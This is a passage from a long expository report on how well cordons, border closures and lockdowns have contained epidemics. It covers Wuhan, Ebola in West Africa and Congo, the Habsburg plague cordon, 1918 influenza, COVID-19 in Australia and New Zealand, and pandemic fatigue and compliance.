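The effect was larger abroad because a much larger share of imported cases there came from Wuhan. Before the closure, the city was the source of about 86% of the cases that travellers carried out of mainland China. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that the cordon reduced exported cases by 77% in early February, which is a delay of about 9 days by the formula. Exports then began to rise again within two to three weeks, mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

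The nine-day average hides large differences between countries. The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites unpublished modelling in which restrictions on travel from China delayed the arrival of infected people by 11 days in Africa and 9 in South America. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that the drop in travel within China prevented 226 exported cases between 28 January and 7 February, a cut of 70%, but delayed a major epidemic in Japan by a median of only two days. An infected traveller had reached Japan by 6 January, so an epidemic could start from cases already in the country.

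### Separating the cordon from everything else

On the day Wuhan closed, China also raised its public health response to the highest level. Cities across the country isolated patients and closed schools, and many banned gatherings or stopped their buses and underground trains. To separate these measures from the cordon, Tian and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the cases that each province had reported, then removed one or both from the model. These are its estimates of confirmed cases outside Wuhan by 19 February:

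| | Without the national response | With the national response |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the cordon** | 744,000 | 199,000 |
| **With the cordon** | 202,000 | 28,000 |

The last figure is close to the 29,839 cases the provinces reported. According to the model, cases would still have been rising on 19 February with either measure alone.

In the table, the cordon looks as effective as all the other measures together, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of three days. If cases double every four or five days, a three-day delay reduces them by between a third and two fifths, but in the model the cordon alone reduces them by 73%. Part of the gap may arise because the three days refer only to each city's first case. Without the cordon, infected people would have kept travelling from Wuhan to cities that already had cases. However, Chinazzi and colleagues' simulation includes that later travel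 and still gives a delay of only about three days, so the 73% is much less certain than the delay.

Other comparisons suggest that reducing transmission mattered more than reducing travel. In Chinazzi and colleagues' simulation, a 40% cut in international travel to and from China left other countries detecting 170 imported cases a day by 1 March. That number fell to 35 with a 90% travel cut, and to 26 when the 40% cut was combined with a one-quarter reduction in transmission in China.

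*Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* estimates that closing Hubei two days earlier would have reduced cases in other provinces by 11.6% by mid-March, while delaying the measures against the epidemic by two days would have increased cases nationwide by 73%. The comparison is not exact, since one change is earlier and the other later, but the gap is large. Tian and colleagues also found no evidence that the travel bans other cities imposed after Wuhan's had reduced their cases. They suggest this may be because the virus had already arrived.

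Kraemer, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of human mobility and control measures on the COVID-19 epidemic*, found that the number of people who had travelled from Wuhan to each province explained 89% of the variation in how many cases the provinces had by 10 February. They expected the daily link between travel and cases to weaken after 1 February, by which time most people infected in Wuhan before the closure would have developed symptoms, and it did. Their records include 515 people outside Hubei who had been to Wuhan and fell ill before 31 January, but only 39 who fell ill later.

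One would expect this if the cordon had stopped new infections from coming out of Wuhan and local transmission had taken over. But Kraemer and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened without a cordon, and they could not separate its effect from that of the other measures.

The three days helped cities that acted on the warning. The 125 cities that introduced controls before finding a case reported an average of 13.0 cases in the first week of their outbreaks, compared with 20.6 in the 171 cities that waited. Cities that act early may differ in other ways, so acting early may not explain the whole difference.

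The cordon did not protect the people inside Wuhan, who depended on measures within the city. *Distinct effectiveness in containing COVID-19 epidemic* estimates that quarantine inside Wuhan from 26 January lowered R only from 2.6 to 2.2. From 10 February, emergency units took in many infected people who had been living among others, and the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from 10 days to 3.2.

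### Cordons against Ebola in West Africa

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill or have died of it. This should make it easier to contain than COVID-19, because health workers can find patients and isolate them before they infect many others. But containing it this way depends on families reporting the sick and handing over the dead, and cordons can make families less willing to do either.

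The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 began in south-eastern Guinea, near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 1 August 2014 the three governments announced that they would seal off the area where their countries meet, which then had about 70% of known cases. Soldiers set up roadblocks. By then the virus had reached all three capitals, and a traveller had carried it by air from Monrovia to Lagos. As in Wuhan, the cordon enclosed most of the infections, but too few to stop the spread. The roadblocks also kept traders from bringing in food and farmers from selling their crops, so the World Food Programme had to supply people in the closed districts.

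In Monrovia, the Liberian government tried to close off a single neighbourhood. West Point is a crowded slum on a peninsula, with tens of thousands of residents and very little sanitation. The government had opened a holding centre there for people with suspected Ebola, but in mid-August residents stormed it and the patients fled. On 20 August police and soldiers sealed off the neighbourhood. When residents tried to break out, soldiers opened fire, and a teenage boy died of his wounds. Food prices rose steeply, and some residents bribed guards to let them through.

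The government had planned to quarantine West Point for 21 days, the longest Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms, but lifted the quarantine after ten. That was too soon to show who was infected, and in the meantime healthy people had been crowded together with anyone who was. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later conceded that the quarantine had been a mistake. Transmission in Liberia fell that autumn without another closure like it, as treatment beds opened, burial teams took over from families and residents began to look for cases themselves.

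Sierra Leone asked its population of about six million to stay at home from 19 to 21 September 2014, while volunteers went door to door to explain Ebola and look for patients. An Ebola quarantine takes 21 days, so the main benefit of a three-day stay-at-home had to come from the search. Officials reported finding more than a hundred new cases, but cases nationwide kept rising for about two more months. The government held another three-day stay-at-home in March 2015, when there were far fewer cases.

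Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity which ran many of the treatment centres, had warned against the September lockdown because, in its experience, coercion drove people into hiding and damaged their trust in health workers. The authorities in Sierra Leone also quarantined households where someone had fallen ill, sometimes with guards outside and late food deliveries. Reporting a fever could therefore mean three weeks shut in with a sick relative and not enough food. Nobody knows how many families hid a patient for this reason, but a patient hidden at home may infect the people who provide care or, if the patient dies, wash the body.

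Airlines and governments also cut flights to the three countries. Poletto and colleagues simulated the effect in 2014 and found that the cuts would delay the spread to new countries by only a few weeks. A similar cut delayed COVID-19 even less, because its cases were doubling every four days rather than every two to four weeks, as Ebola cases were. The cuts also made it harder to bring in the medical staff and supplies needed to end the Ebola epidemic at its source.

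### A closed border in 2026

The second-largest Ebola outbreak on record began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. It involves Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus in West Africa. By 7 September the country had 6,757 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By 2 December WHO had counted 12,550, of whom 6,209 had died.

The Congolese authorities restricted movement around the centre of the outbreak, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. They stopped commercial flights from the city of Bunia, allowed them to resume, and stopped them again a few days later, as allAfrica's *Les autorités suspendent à nouveau les vols commerciaux face à Ebola* (2026) reports. Humanitarian flights continued. To reduce contact within the province, an order of 29 June closed public swimming pools and prohibited people from touching a dead body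 before a response team arrived, according to Radio Okapi's *Des mesures renforcées pour stopper la propagation d’Ebola en Ituri* (2026).

Uganda closed its border with Congo in late May, about two weeks after Congo declared the Ebola outbreak. The closure officially exempted cargo, but *Traders face big losses after Uganda closes Congo border* (Muhumuza, 2026) reported plantain rotting in trucks stuck in long queues on both sides. In June Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, asked Uganda to reconsider and said that blanket travel restrictions do not work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda should reconsider Congo border closure over Ebola* (2026).

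Uganda's figures partly support the closure. The country had 19 confirmed cases by 9 June and only 20 when it declared itself free of Ebola in late July, even though the outbreak in Congo was growing quickly. But Karugaba (2026), in *Why Uganda’s border markets remain closed despite end of Ebola declaration*, reports that 15 of the 20 had caught the virus in Congo and the other five had caught it while caring for them. So the 20 known patients infected five people in Uganda, which gives an R (the average number of people each patient infects) of about 0.25. With an R that low, more arrivals would have meant more patients, but not an epidemic. The closure may well have prevented some cases, but finding and isolating patients would probably have contained the disease even with an open border.

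People also crossed the closed border. allAfrica's *Minister Ayume Calls for Patience As Uganda Keeps DRC Border Closed* (2026) describes Congolese people evading patrols at unofficial crossings to buy food, trade or find casual work. In October a man travelled from Congo through Uganda to Nairobi, where he died of Ebola. ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls* (2026) reports that Uganda tightened its controls later that month and that citizens returning from Congo must quarantine for 21 days at their own expense. Anyone who cannot afford that has a strong reason to avoid the official crossings, where health workers could check them.

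Even if some infected travellers get through, travel restrictions can help for longer in an outbreak like this one than they did around Wuhan. Congo's outbreak held roughly steady, averaging about 69 new confirmed cases a day from early June to early September and about 67 a day from then until early December, so the delay formula does not apply. If an infected traveller would otherwise arrive every two weeks, stopping 90% of them means one arrives about every 20 weeks, for as long as the outbreak stays the same size. But the harm from closing the border lasts just as long, and the border was still closed in mid-November.

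The traveller whom Uganda had failed to stop at its border reached Kenya. After he died, Kenyan health officials quarantined his relatives and the health workers who had been in close contact with him. By 20 October the country had nine confirmed cases including his, according to CDC's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The other eight people were already in quarantine when they were diagnosed, and Kenya reported no spread in the wider community.

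## Can a border keep a disease out for years?

A border can keep a disease out for years if guards are in place before it arrives, travellers are quarantined long enough for any infection to show, and officials quickly contain the few infections that get through. The Habsburg Monarchy largely managed this against plague from the mid-1740s until the disease disappeared from the Balkans around 1840. New Zealand and Australia did the same against COVID-19 for more than a year. Closing a border does much less once the disease is spreading inside the country, as it was in most countries that banned travel in 2020 and 2021.

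### How the Habsburg cordon worked

Plague is a bacterial disease that fleas usually carry from rats to people, and it killed about half of those who caught it. By the early eighteenth century it was disappearing from western Europe but not from the Ottoman Empire. Bronza (2019), in *Austrian Measures for Prevention and Control of the Plague Epidemic*, records plague in Istanbul in 64 years of that century and in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina in 41. Those provinces lay just across the border from the Habsburg Monarchy, which ruled Austria, Bohemia and Hungary from Vienna.

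At first the Habsburg authorities set up cordons only when plague approached. These slowed epidemics but often failed to stop them. For example, plague entered Hungary in 1709 and reached Vienna about three years later. Each cordon also interrupted trade with the Ottoman Empire, at a time when the authorities were trying to expand that trade. Pešalj (2019), in *Monitoring migrations*, traces the permanent cordon to the epidemic of 1726 and 1727. From then on, officials lengthened or shortened the quarantine at the border as news came in, but they kept it in place for decades.

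The permanent cordon was meant to keep the border open. A travel ban turns away healthy people along with infected ones. In principle, a long enough quarantine can let every healthy traveller through and almost no infected ones, because infected travellers fall ill before it ends.

Quarantine at a border delays healthy travelers too. Pešalj describes a girl named Ruscha who crossed the Danube in September 1753 from the Ottoman town of Grocka to Habsburg Pančevo, a journey of several hours. Officials knew that her home area was free of epidemics, and a surgeon found no sign of disease. She still spent four weeks in the quarantine station and paid for her own food and firewood.

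The first permanent line lasted about ten years, with no major outbreak until war with the Ottomans began in 1737. As the Habsburg army retreated, officials had to keep moving the quarantine stations, and the soldiers brought plague into Transylvania and the Banat, a border province now divided mainly between Romania and Serbia. A reserve line along the Tisza, Mureş and Danube rivers failed to contain it. Plague reached Buda, the Hungarian capital, in March 1739. It stopped only after the war ended that September, at the edge of Lower Austria, just short of Vienna. Pešalj concludes that such a system needs peace and a stable border.

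The authorities began a second line in 1740, along the border set by the peace treaty, but plague kept returning across Hungary until 1744. By the mid-1750s there were 18 quarantine stations along some 1,800 kilometres of border, and crossing anywhere else was illegal. Watchtowers stood between the stations, each tower within sight of the next. Kambič (2024), in *Habsburški mejni kordon proti Osmanskemu cesarstvu kot branik zdravja*, puts their number at more than 2,000 by the mid-1760s, or about one every 900 metres.

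According to an estimate from 1823, the cordon needed at least 4,179 guards in healthy times, 6,798 when plague was in distant Ottoman provinces and 10,066 when it reached the border, or about one guard every 180 metres. Guards usually changed every week, so Pešalj estimates that the cordon occupied three times as many men, including those travelling to or from their posts.

The Habsburgs could afford the cordon because its guards, peasants from the Military Border, served without pay and covered their own costs. The Military Border was a strip of land under army rule where families held farmland in return for service. In healthy years, the guards spent an average of 52 days on the cordon. In one Slavonian regiment in 1817, the average was 168 days, which left the men little time to farm.

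The line was weaker where there were no such soldiers. Armed peasants guarded the mountain paths of Transylvania until the 1760s, and a physician who inspected them in 1752 concluded that the province was practically open to anyone who knew the paths. Plague killed about 4,000 people in Transylvania and a nearby Hungarian county in 1755 and 1756. The government extended the Military Border to Transylvania in the following decade, partly to fix this weakness.

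Surgeons at the stations examined travellers daily from a safe distance. If anyone showed symptoms, quarantine restarted for all the passengers. Officials believed that plague came from a poisonous vapour that clung to people and to materials such as wool, cotton and fur. Servants aired, washed or smoked these goods, then put their arms inside the bales or slept on the furs to see whether they would fall ill. In February 1768 three servants at Zemun, opposite Belgrade, caught plague after sleeping on sheep fleeces. Staff also pierced and fumigated letters and soaked coins in vinegar, the historian Christian Promitzer said in an interview with the Austrian Science Fund (FWF). The vapour theory was wrong, but holding the goods was sensible, because infected fleas can survive in cloth and fur for weeks.

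The length of quarantine depended on the news from Ottoman territory.

| Situation in the neighbouring Ottoman provinces | Quarantine for people before 1785 | Quarantine for people after 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| No plague | 21 days | None |
| Plague suspected | 28 days | 10 days |
| Plague present | 42 days, or a closed border | 20 days |

Accurate news could spare travellers weeks of waiting, but the people who had it often had reasons to lie. In 1759 an Ottoman official on the Danube tried to hide an outbreak to avoid losing customs revenue. Some merchants invented outbreaks, because a longer quarantine raised the price of Ottoman goods. Station directors therefore sent spies. In November 1755 the director at Pančevo gave a villager money to pose as a merchant and sent him through Niš, Sofia, Plovdiv and Thessaloniki to check a rumour of plague. He returned in January and reported that he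 had found no plague.

Officials sometimes went far beyond what the danger required. In August 1754 they made people entering the Banat wait 56 days, although the nearest plague was in southern Macedonia and Istanbul. In 1766 they ordered up to 84 days for cotton and wool, and up to 168 days in plague times at stations with two successive quarantines. Three years later the commission in charge admitted that these periods were absurd, since its physicians agreed that plague appeared within 21 days. Closing the border completely was worse. When officials stopped all traffic with Bosnia in 1763, the poor district of Lika lost its grain imports and many people there went hungry.

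New rules in 1770 limited quarantine to 42 days. The shorter times of 1785 were based on a proposal by Adam Chenot, a physician who had observed plague cases at the stations. The Vienna medical faculty rejected his proposal six times, but Emperor Joseph II insisted on a version of it for people, while goods still had to wait 21 to 42 days. Chenot was right about people, since plague normally appears within about a week of infection. Trade with the Ottoman Empire grew throughout the century and peaked between 1775 and 1815, so quarantine did not prevent that growth, though it may have slowed it.

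### Did the cordon end plague in central Europe?

Plague returned to Transylvania in 1770, and in 1795 it broke out in Srem, a district between the Danube and the Sava, where it killed more than 2,000 people in the town of Irig alone. These outbreaks contradict Bronza's claim that plague no longer appeared in Habsburg lands once the cordon was complete, after 1763. Bronza argues that the cordon was very effective based on that claim and on the contrast with Russia, Poland and Venetian territory, where plague remained common until 1785.

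The authorities contained the Srem epidemic with measures inside the district. In *The Archbishopric of Karlovac in the Service of Health*, Ninković and Vasin describe how a royal commissioner and a senior Orthodox cleric travelled together to every infected place in the county. The health commission issued its orders through the Church, because priests could reach all the residents and knew them personally. The priests also explained that changes to services and funerals did not conflict with Orthodox teaching. The epidemic ended in 1796 without spreading across the Monarchy.

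The comparison with neighbouring states is better evidence for the cordon. Venice relied on temporary land cordons to protect Dalmatia, which had six epidemics between 1731 and 1784. Russia had no permanent cordon either, and plague killed at least 50,000 people in Moscow in the early 1770s. But that epidemic had started among Russian troops fighting the Ottomans, much as the 1738 epidemic had among Habsburg troops, so a permanent cordon might not have prevented it.

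Plague was also retreating from Europe for other reasons. It had begun to disappear from Spain, Portugal and Italy in the 1670s, half a century before the cordon. Port quarantines may have helped, and so may changes in trade, housing or rat populations. In *Controlling the Geographical Spread of Infectious Disease*, Cliff, Smallman-Raynor and Stevens (2009) reconstruct a similar line of towers, patrol boats and cavalry around the Italian coast and judge it not especially successful against plague.

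Some people also got past the Habsburg line. According to *Kuga, kontumaci i karantena* (Buczynski 2021), guards had orders at the highest alert to shoot anyone who crossed illegally, but illegal crossings did not decline significantly. Pešalj tells of a man from Zemun who left his wife in 1762 and fled to Ottoman territory with his lover. A friend secretly crossed to Belgrade several times to beg him to come home, and the authorities found out only when the man returned a year and a half later. Crossings like these may have mattered little when there was no plague nearby. When there was, an infected smuggler would probably have fallen ill within days, often still near the border, where soldiers could close off a village.

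Plague was still common in the Ottoman lands across the border after 1744, so its later retreat there cannot explain why the Habsburg lands suffered so little. That retreat did end the threat, however. The Ottomans introduced their own quarantine in 1838, and plague disappeared from the Balkans in 1840, from Syria in 1842, from Anatolia in 1843 and from Egypt in 1844. The timing suggests that quarantine at the source worked, although plague may already have been declining. The Habsburgs went on checking every traveller until the 1850s, years after plague had disappeared from the Balkans.

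The cordon probably reduced plague in the Habsburg lands to a few regional outbreaks, which officials could then contain. Its methods suited plague because most infected people soon become visibly ill. Quarantine did not stop cholera from spreading across Europe in 1830 and 1831. Many people infected with cholera have no symptoms and can pass through quarantine unnoticed, and contaminated water spreads the disease further.

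### Islands in the influenza pandemic of 1918

An island has fewer entry points to guard. On 7 November 1918 the steamer Talune reached Apia in Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's military rule, with influenza on board. Officials let the passengers land, and about 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. In American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, nobody is known to have died of the pandemic. Governor John Poyer quarantined arriving ships, and islanders patrolled the shore to turn back boats from Western Samoa.

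The two Samoas shared a language and a way of life, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but they are only one pair of territories. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared 11 territories in the region. Four, including American Samoa and mainland Australia, had apparently delayed or kept out the pandemic with strict maritime quarantine, and they had lower death rates than the others.

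Australia began quarantining ships in October 1918. Over about seven months, officials checked 323 ships and found influenza on 174. Of the 81,510 people on board, 1,102 were infected. But the disease was spreading in Melbourne by January 1919, and it killed 12,000 to 15,000 Australians, or two to three in every thousand. In New Zealand, where the main wave came in late 1918, about eight in every thousand died.

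Delay alone does not normally reduce the number of people eventually infected, so Australia may have done better because the virus had become milder by 1919, or because its states had time to prepare. If the virus had become milder, Australia was partly lucky, since officials in October 1918 could not have known that it would.

### New Zealand and Australia in the COVID-19 pandemic

New Zealand and Australia closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and soon required returning residents to spend 14 days in guarded hotels. At the same time they used lockdowns to bring R below 1 at home. By June New Zealand had no known active cases, and for most of the next year its residents could go to work, school and concerts as usual.

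In *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID-19 outbreaks in Australia and New Zealand*, Grout, Katar and colleagues (2021) counted 32 escapes of the virus from quarantine by mid-June 2021, about one every two weeks. That was 5 escapes for every 100,000 travellers, or about 6 for every 1,000 infected people in quarantine. The worst, from two Melbourne quarantine hotels in mid-2020, led to about 800 deaths and a lockdown of nearly four months.

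If we count each escape as one infected traveller getting through, the leakage was about 0.6%. For an epidemic that doubles every five days, the delay formula then gives only 37 days. The two countries held out far longer because they limited arrivals, so the number of infected travellers did not keep rising with the epidemic abroad. They also traced contacts and, when necessary, locked down to end the outbreaks that followed most escapes, and the delay restarted each time they succeeded.

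The Delta variant spread faster than earlier variants, so outbreaks became harder to end. In June 2021 it infected a Sydney driver who transported airline crews, and this time New South Wales could not eliminate the virus. Delta reached New Zealand from Sydney in August, and in October the government there announced it would move away from elimination.

By then both countries were vaccinating quickly. Australia let its citizens travel freely again from November 2021 and admitted vaccinated tourists from February 2022. New Zealand reopened in stages between February and July 2022. When foreign tourists returned, about nine in ten adults in both countries had received two doses of vaccine.

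WHO estimated that deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 were about 28 per 100,000 people per year below the expected level in both countries, compared with 140 above it in the United States and 109 above in the United Kingdom. The shortfall was partly because influenza nearly disappeared.

The two countries postponed most infections until after they reopened, when vaccines protected people from the worst of the disease. Australia's Actuaries Institute counted about 20,200 (12%) more deaths than expected in 2022, roughly half of them directly from COVID-19. Plank and colleagues estimated that New Zealand had about 1,000 (0.7%) more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, with a margin of error that includes zero.

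Hong Kong shows how much the death toll after a border failed depended on vaccination. It also kept the virus almost entirely out for long periods. When the Omicron variant began spreading there in early 2022, only about half of residents aged 60 or over had received two doses. Thousands of people died within weeks, most of them old and unvaccinated.

### When travel bans do little

If 1% of a country's new infections are imported and that share stays constant, a complete travel ban slows the epidemic about as much as a 1% cut in everyone's contacts at home. When nearly all new infections are imported, as in New Zealand in late 2020, border controls matter more than any other measure.

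Russell, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, estimated this share for most countries by combining flight numbers with estimates of how common infection was at each end of a route. At 2019 travel volumes, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September, the virus was spreading widely within many countries, and imported cases would have made up no more than 10% of infections in 106 of 162 countries even at 2019 travel volumes. At the reduced travel volumes of 2020, they made up less than 1% in 44 countries.

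In 22 of those 44 countries, R was also far enough from 1 that imported cases could not make a shrinking epidemic grow. Russell and colleagues judged that these countries had the least to gain from travel restrictions. All these counts have wide intervals because they depend on how many infections each country failed to detect.

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, included 62 studies in *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues, 2021). Of these, 49 were models and only 13 used observed data. Most of the studies found that restricting travel across borders had some benefit, but its size varied greatly and the reviewers had little confidence in the evidence. They found that checking travellers for symptoms was likely to miss many infections, and that quarantine worked better, especially combined with testing.

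The travel bans on southern Africa in late 2021 came after Omicron had already spread beyond the region. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November, and within days dozens of countries had banned or restricted travel from the region. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. The American ban exempted citizens and permanent residents, and it took effect on 29 November, a week after the first person diagnosed with Omicron in the United States had landed.

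Omicron cases were doubling about every three days in many places, so even a timely ban that stopped 90% of infected travellers would have delayed the variant by only about ten days. The bans also missed most of the countries it was spreading from. In *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*, Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) used virus genomes to reconstruct how Omicron spread between countries, and estimated that South Africa was the source of no more than 2% of that spread.

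## How long do people keep to restrictions?

People can keep to demanding restrictions for months, but usually less strictly as time passes. In 2020 people in most countries gradually went out more, even where the rules had not changed. But many Britons with symptoms went out from the start of the pandemic, often because they could not afford to stay in. Rules that cut off computers also weaken over time, as employees find ways round them and administrators grant exceptions that nobody later removes.

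### What "pandemic fatigue" means

By the autumn of 2020, European governments were reporting that people had become less careful. *Pandemic fatigue* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2020) defined the problem as "demotivation to follow recommended protective behaviours" that emerges gradually. The November revision defined it as distress that can lead to such demotivation.

People can become less careful for reasons that have little to do with being tired. Some are still willing to follow a rule but no longer can, for example because their savings have run out, and an appeal for patience does not help them. Others go out more because the danger has fallen, which may be sensible.

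Fatigue seems to be one reason people stop keeping to restrictions. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports that, in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those who felt more fatigue said they followed health advice less. It also reports an experiment with 1,584 people in which making participants feel more demotivated lowered their intention to comply. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises surveys of eight Western countries by Jørgensen and colleagues, who found that fatigue grew with time and with stricter policies. Fatigue also grew when the pandemic became less severe, so even self-reported fatigue may partly reflect lower risk.

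### How quickly behaviour changed

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone location data from 124. They adjusted for how strict each country's rules were at the time, so that people who went out more because the rules had eased would not count as less compliant. They then compared the first 30 days of restrictions with later months in 2020.

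Self-reported distancing had fallen by 15% five to six months after restrictions began. In the phone data, the fall was 44% for time spent at home and 46% for staying away from shops and places of recreation. Distancing then recovered slightly. Mask-wearing rose throughout and was 48% higher by the last months of the surveys, partly because masks had been scarce at first. People had evidently not tired of every precaution, and wearing a mask took little effort.

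Distancing fell by similar amounts in the surveys and the phone data when measured in standard deviations, by 0.76 in the surveys and by 0.65 and 0.70 in the phone data. In their original units, the phone data seem to show a decline three times as large as the surveys do, but much of that gap may come from the difference in units. People answered the surveys on a five-point scale, where even someone who gives up distancing altogether scores 1.

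Lower risk explains only part of the decline. When Petherick and colleagues also allowed for whether deaths were rising, for internet searches about COVID and for temperature, the falls in the phone data shrank by about a fifth, to 35% and 36%.

Italy offers a closer look at how the strictness of rules matters. From November 2020 the government placed each region in a yellow, orange or red tier according to its weekly risk. The yellow tier included a night curfew, and the red tier a general order to stay at home. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, used Facebook data on movement and Google data on time at home to follow the 20 regions for about seven months. Their model gives these estimates, in which the daily changes combine the general trend with the trend within each tier:

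| Tier | Movement at first, compared with normal | Daily change in movement | Time at home at first, compared with normal | Daily change in time at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −41% | +0.24 points | +19% | −0.08 points |
| Orange | −30% | +0.09 points | +15% | −0.03 points |
| Yellow | −21% | +0.07 points | +12% | −0.06 points |

Overall, Delussu and colleagues say adherence fell twice as fast in the strictest tier as in the mildest. The ratio was about three for movement and one and a half for time at home, so "twice" is a fair but imprecise middle figure. Controlling for local cases, hospital admissions or intensive-care admissions did not change the result.

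The red tier still kept people at home far more than the yellow tier did. At the rates in the table, movement under a red tier would have taken about four months to rise to the yellow tier's level. The general trend was a larger problem, adding about 15 points to movement over six months. A region entering the red tier in May would therefore have begun with movement about 26% below normal, only a slightly larger reduction than under the yellow tier in November. Some of that rise may be due to warmer weather and vaccination.

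Estimates of how quickly restrictions lose their effect on movement vary. The global study *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* estimates a loss of one third in a month, whereas Italy's red tier lost about a sixth in the same period.

It is harder to show that waning compliance caused deaths. *Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) examined 152 countries up to the end of 2020 and found that tightening restrictions reduced deaths less in countries that had already spent 120 days under strict lockdown. But the effect on R did not change significantly, and the effect on mobility was only slightly weaker, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had largely stopped complying, both effects should have weakened clearly. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that better treatment and testing may also have left lockdowns with fewer deaths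 to prevent.

### Did people tire, or could they not afford to comply?

Several British psychologists argued that the idea of pandemic fatigue was wrong and harmful, because it gave governments a reason to delay restrictions and to blame the public. Reicher and Drury, in *Pandemic fatigue?*, wrote in January 2021 that at least 90% of people were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. They suggested that people underestimate compliance because the news covers house parties but not people at home watching television. Michie, West and Harvey, in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, found in British surveys that complete compliance fell early on but changed little or not at all after July 2020.

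This is compatible with the decline that Petherick and colleagues found. Someone who saw nobody at first and now sees a friend once a week may still report following the rules most of the time, so reported compliance can stay above 90% while contacts rise. Britain may also have been unusual. *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance* cites an American study in which compliance fell in every region between April and late November 2020, with the largest fall in distancing.

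The psychologists' case is much stronger for self-isolation. Only about 18 to 20% of Britons with symptoms stayed at home for the whole isolation period. Michie and colleagues pointed out that this share had been low throughout the pandemic, so growing fatigue could not explain it. Reicher and Drury cite data from the first lockdown showing that the most deprived people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the most affluent, though they were equally motivated.

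The 18% figure makes compliance look worse than it was. Smith, Potts and colleagues (*Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, 2021) later asked when people had first gone out, and stopped counting trips made after the required ten days. On that measure, 42.5% had isolated fully between November 2020 and January 2021. This still counts a single brief outing as a failure. *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases* criticises that approach because such an outing may carry negligible risk.

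In early 2021 the Office for National Statistics surveyed people in England who had tested positive, and more than 80% said they had fully followed the rules. But people who get tested are probably more willing to isolate than those who don't. Across the surveys by Smith and colleagues, only 18% of people with symptoms had asked for a test.

Hardship explains who stayed at home better than it explains why people went out more over time. After allowing for the rules, Petherick and colleagues found that visits to shops and places of recreation had risen after five to six months by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 points in low-income ones. If money had been the main cause of the decline in adherence, the rise should have been larger in the poorer countries. Low-income countries had cut such visits less to begin with, as one would expect if many people there had to go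 out to earn a living. Within countries, adherence declined by similar amounts among people with and without jobs.

### What helped people comply

Paying people to stay at home probably helps, though the evidence is weaker than its popularity suggests. In an Israeli survey early in the pandemic, Bodas and Peleg found that 94% of respondents said they would self-isolate if the state replaced their lost wages, but only 57% if it did not. The survey did not measure whether people actually did so. Reicher and Drury report that up to 95% complied in New York, which offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, but their evidence includes a personal communication from a member of the mayor's advisory group.

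Lost income also discouraged people from reporting a positive test, according to *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK*. So support may help officials find infected people as well as keep them at home. Evidence from the household quarantines for Ebola in West Africa also suggested this.

Distancing declined more slowly in countries where people trusted strangers more, possibly because staying at home seems worthwhile only if others do the same. Visits to shops and places of recreation rose by up to 24 points in the less trusting countries, compared with 15 in the more trusting ones. But the more trusting countries had started with less distancing, and by late 2020 they had only caught up with the others. Trust in institutions made no clear difference to the decline.

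In a German experiment described in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, a longer lockdown reduced support far more than a more extensive one did. A clear end date should therefore help, provided the government keeps to it. Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues surveyed Italians during the first lockdown and found that those who would be surprised by an extension were less willing to keep isolating.

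### Shanghai and the end of zero-COVID

In late March 2022 Shanghai's government announced that it would lock down the city's 25 million residents in two halves, for about four days each, but most were confined for around two months. Guards and fences kept people inside their housing compounds, so the lockdown depended much less on their willingness to comply than European lockdowns had. Reported infections peaked at about 27,000 a day in mid-April and fell below 100 a day by the end of May. Force kept the restrictions in place long enough to suppress the outbreak, but many residents ran short of food and some could not get medical care for other illnesses, which made the restrictions hard to repeat.

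That autumn, outbreaks grew in many Chinese cities. On 11 November the national government eased some rules. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, where many residents had lived under restrictions for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers had hindered the rescue, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December the government ended most lockdowns and mass testing.

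In *Estimating the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BF.7 in Beijing* (2023), Leung, Lau and colleagues estimated that R in Beijing had reached 3.4 by 18 November, so the controls were failing there before the protests began. By 22 December about three quarters of the city's residents had caught the virus. In 1918, American cities that reopened early had also seen infections return, but China had kept most of its population uninfected for almost three years.

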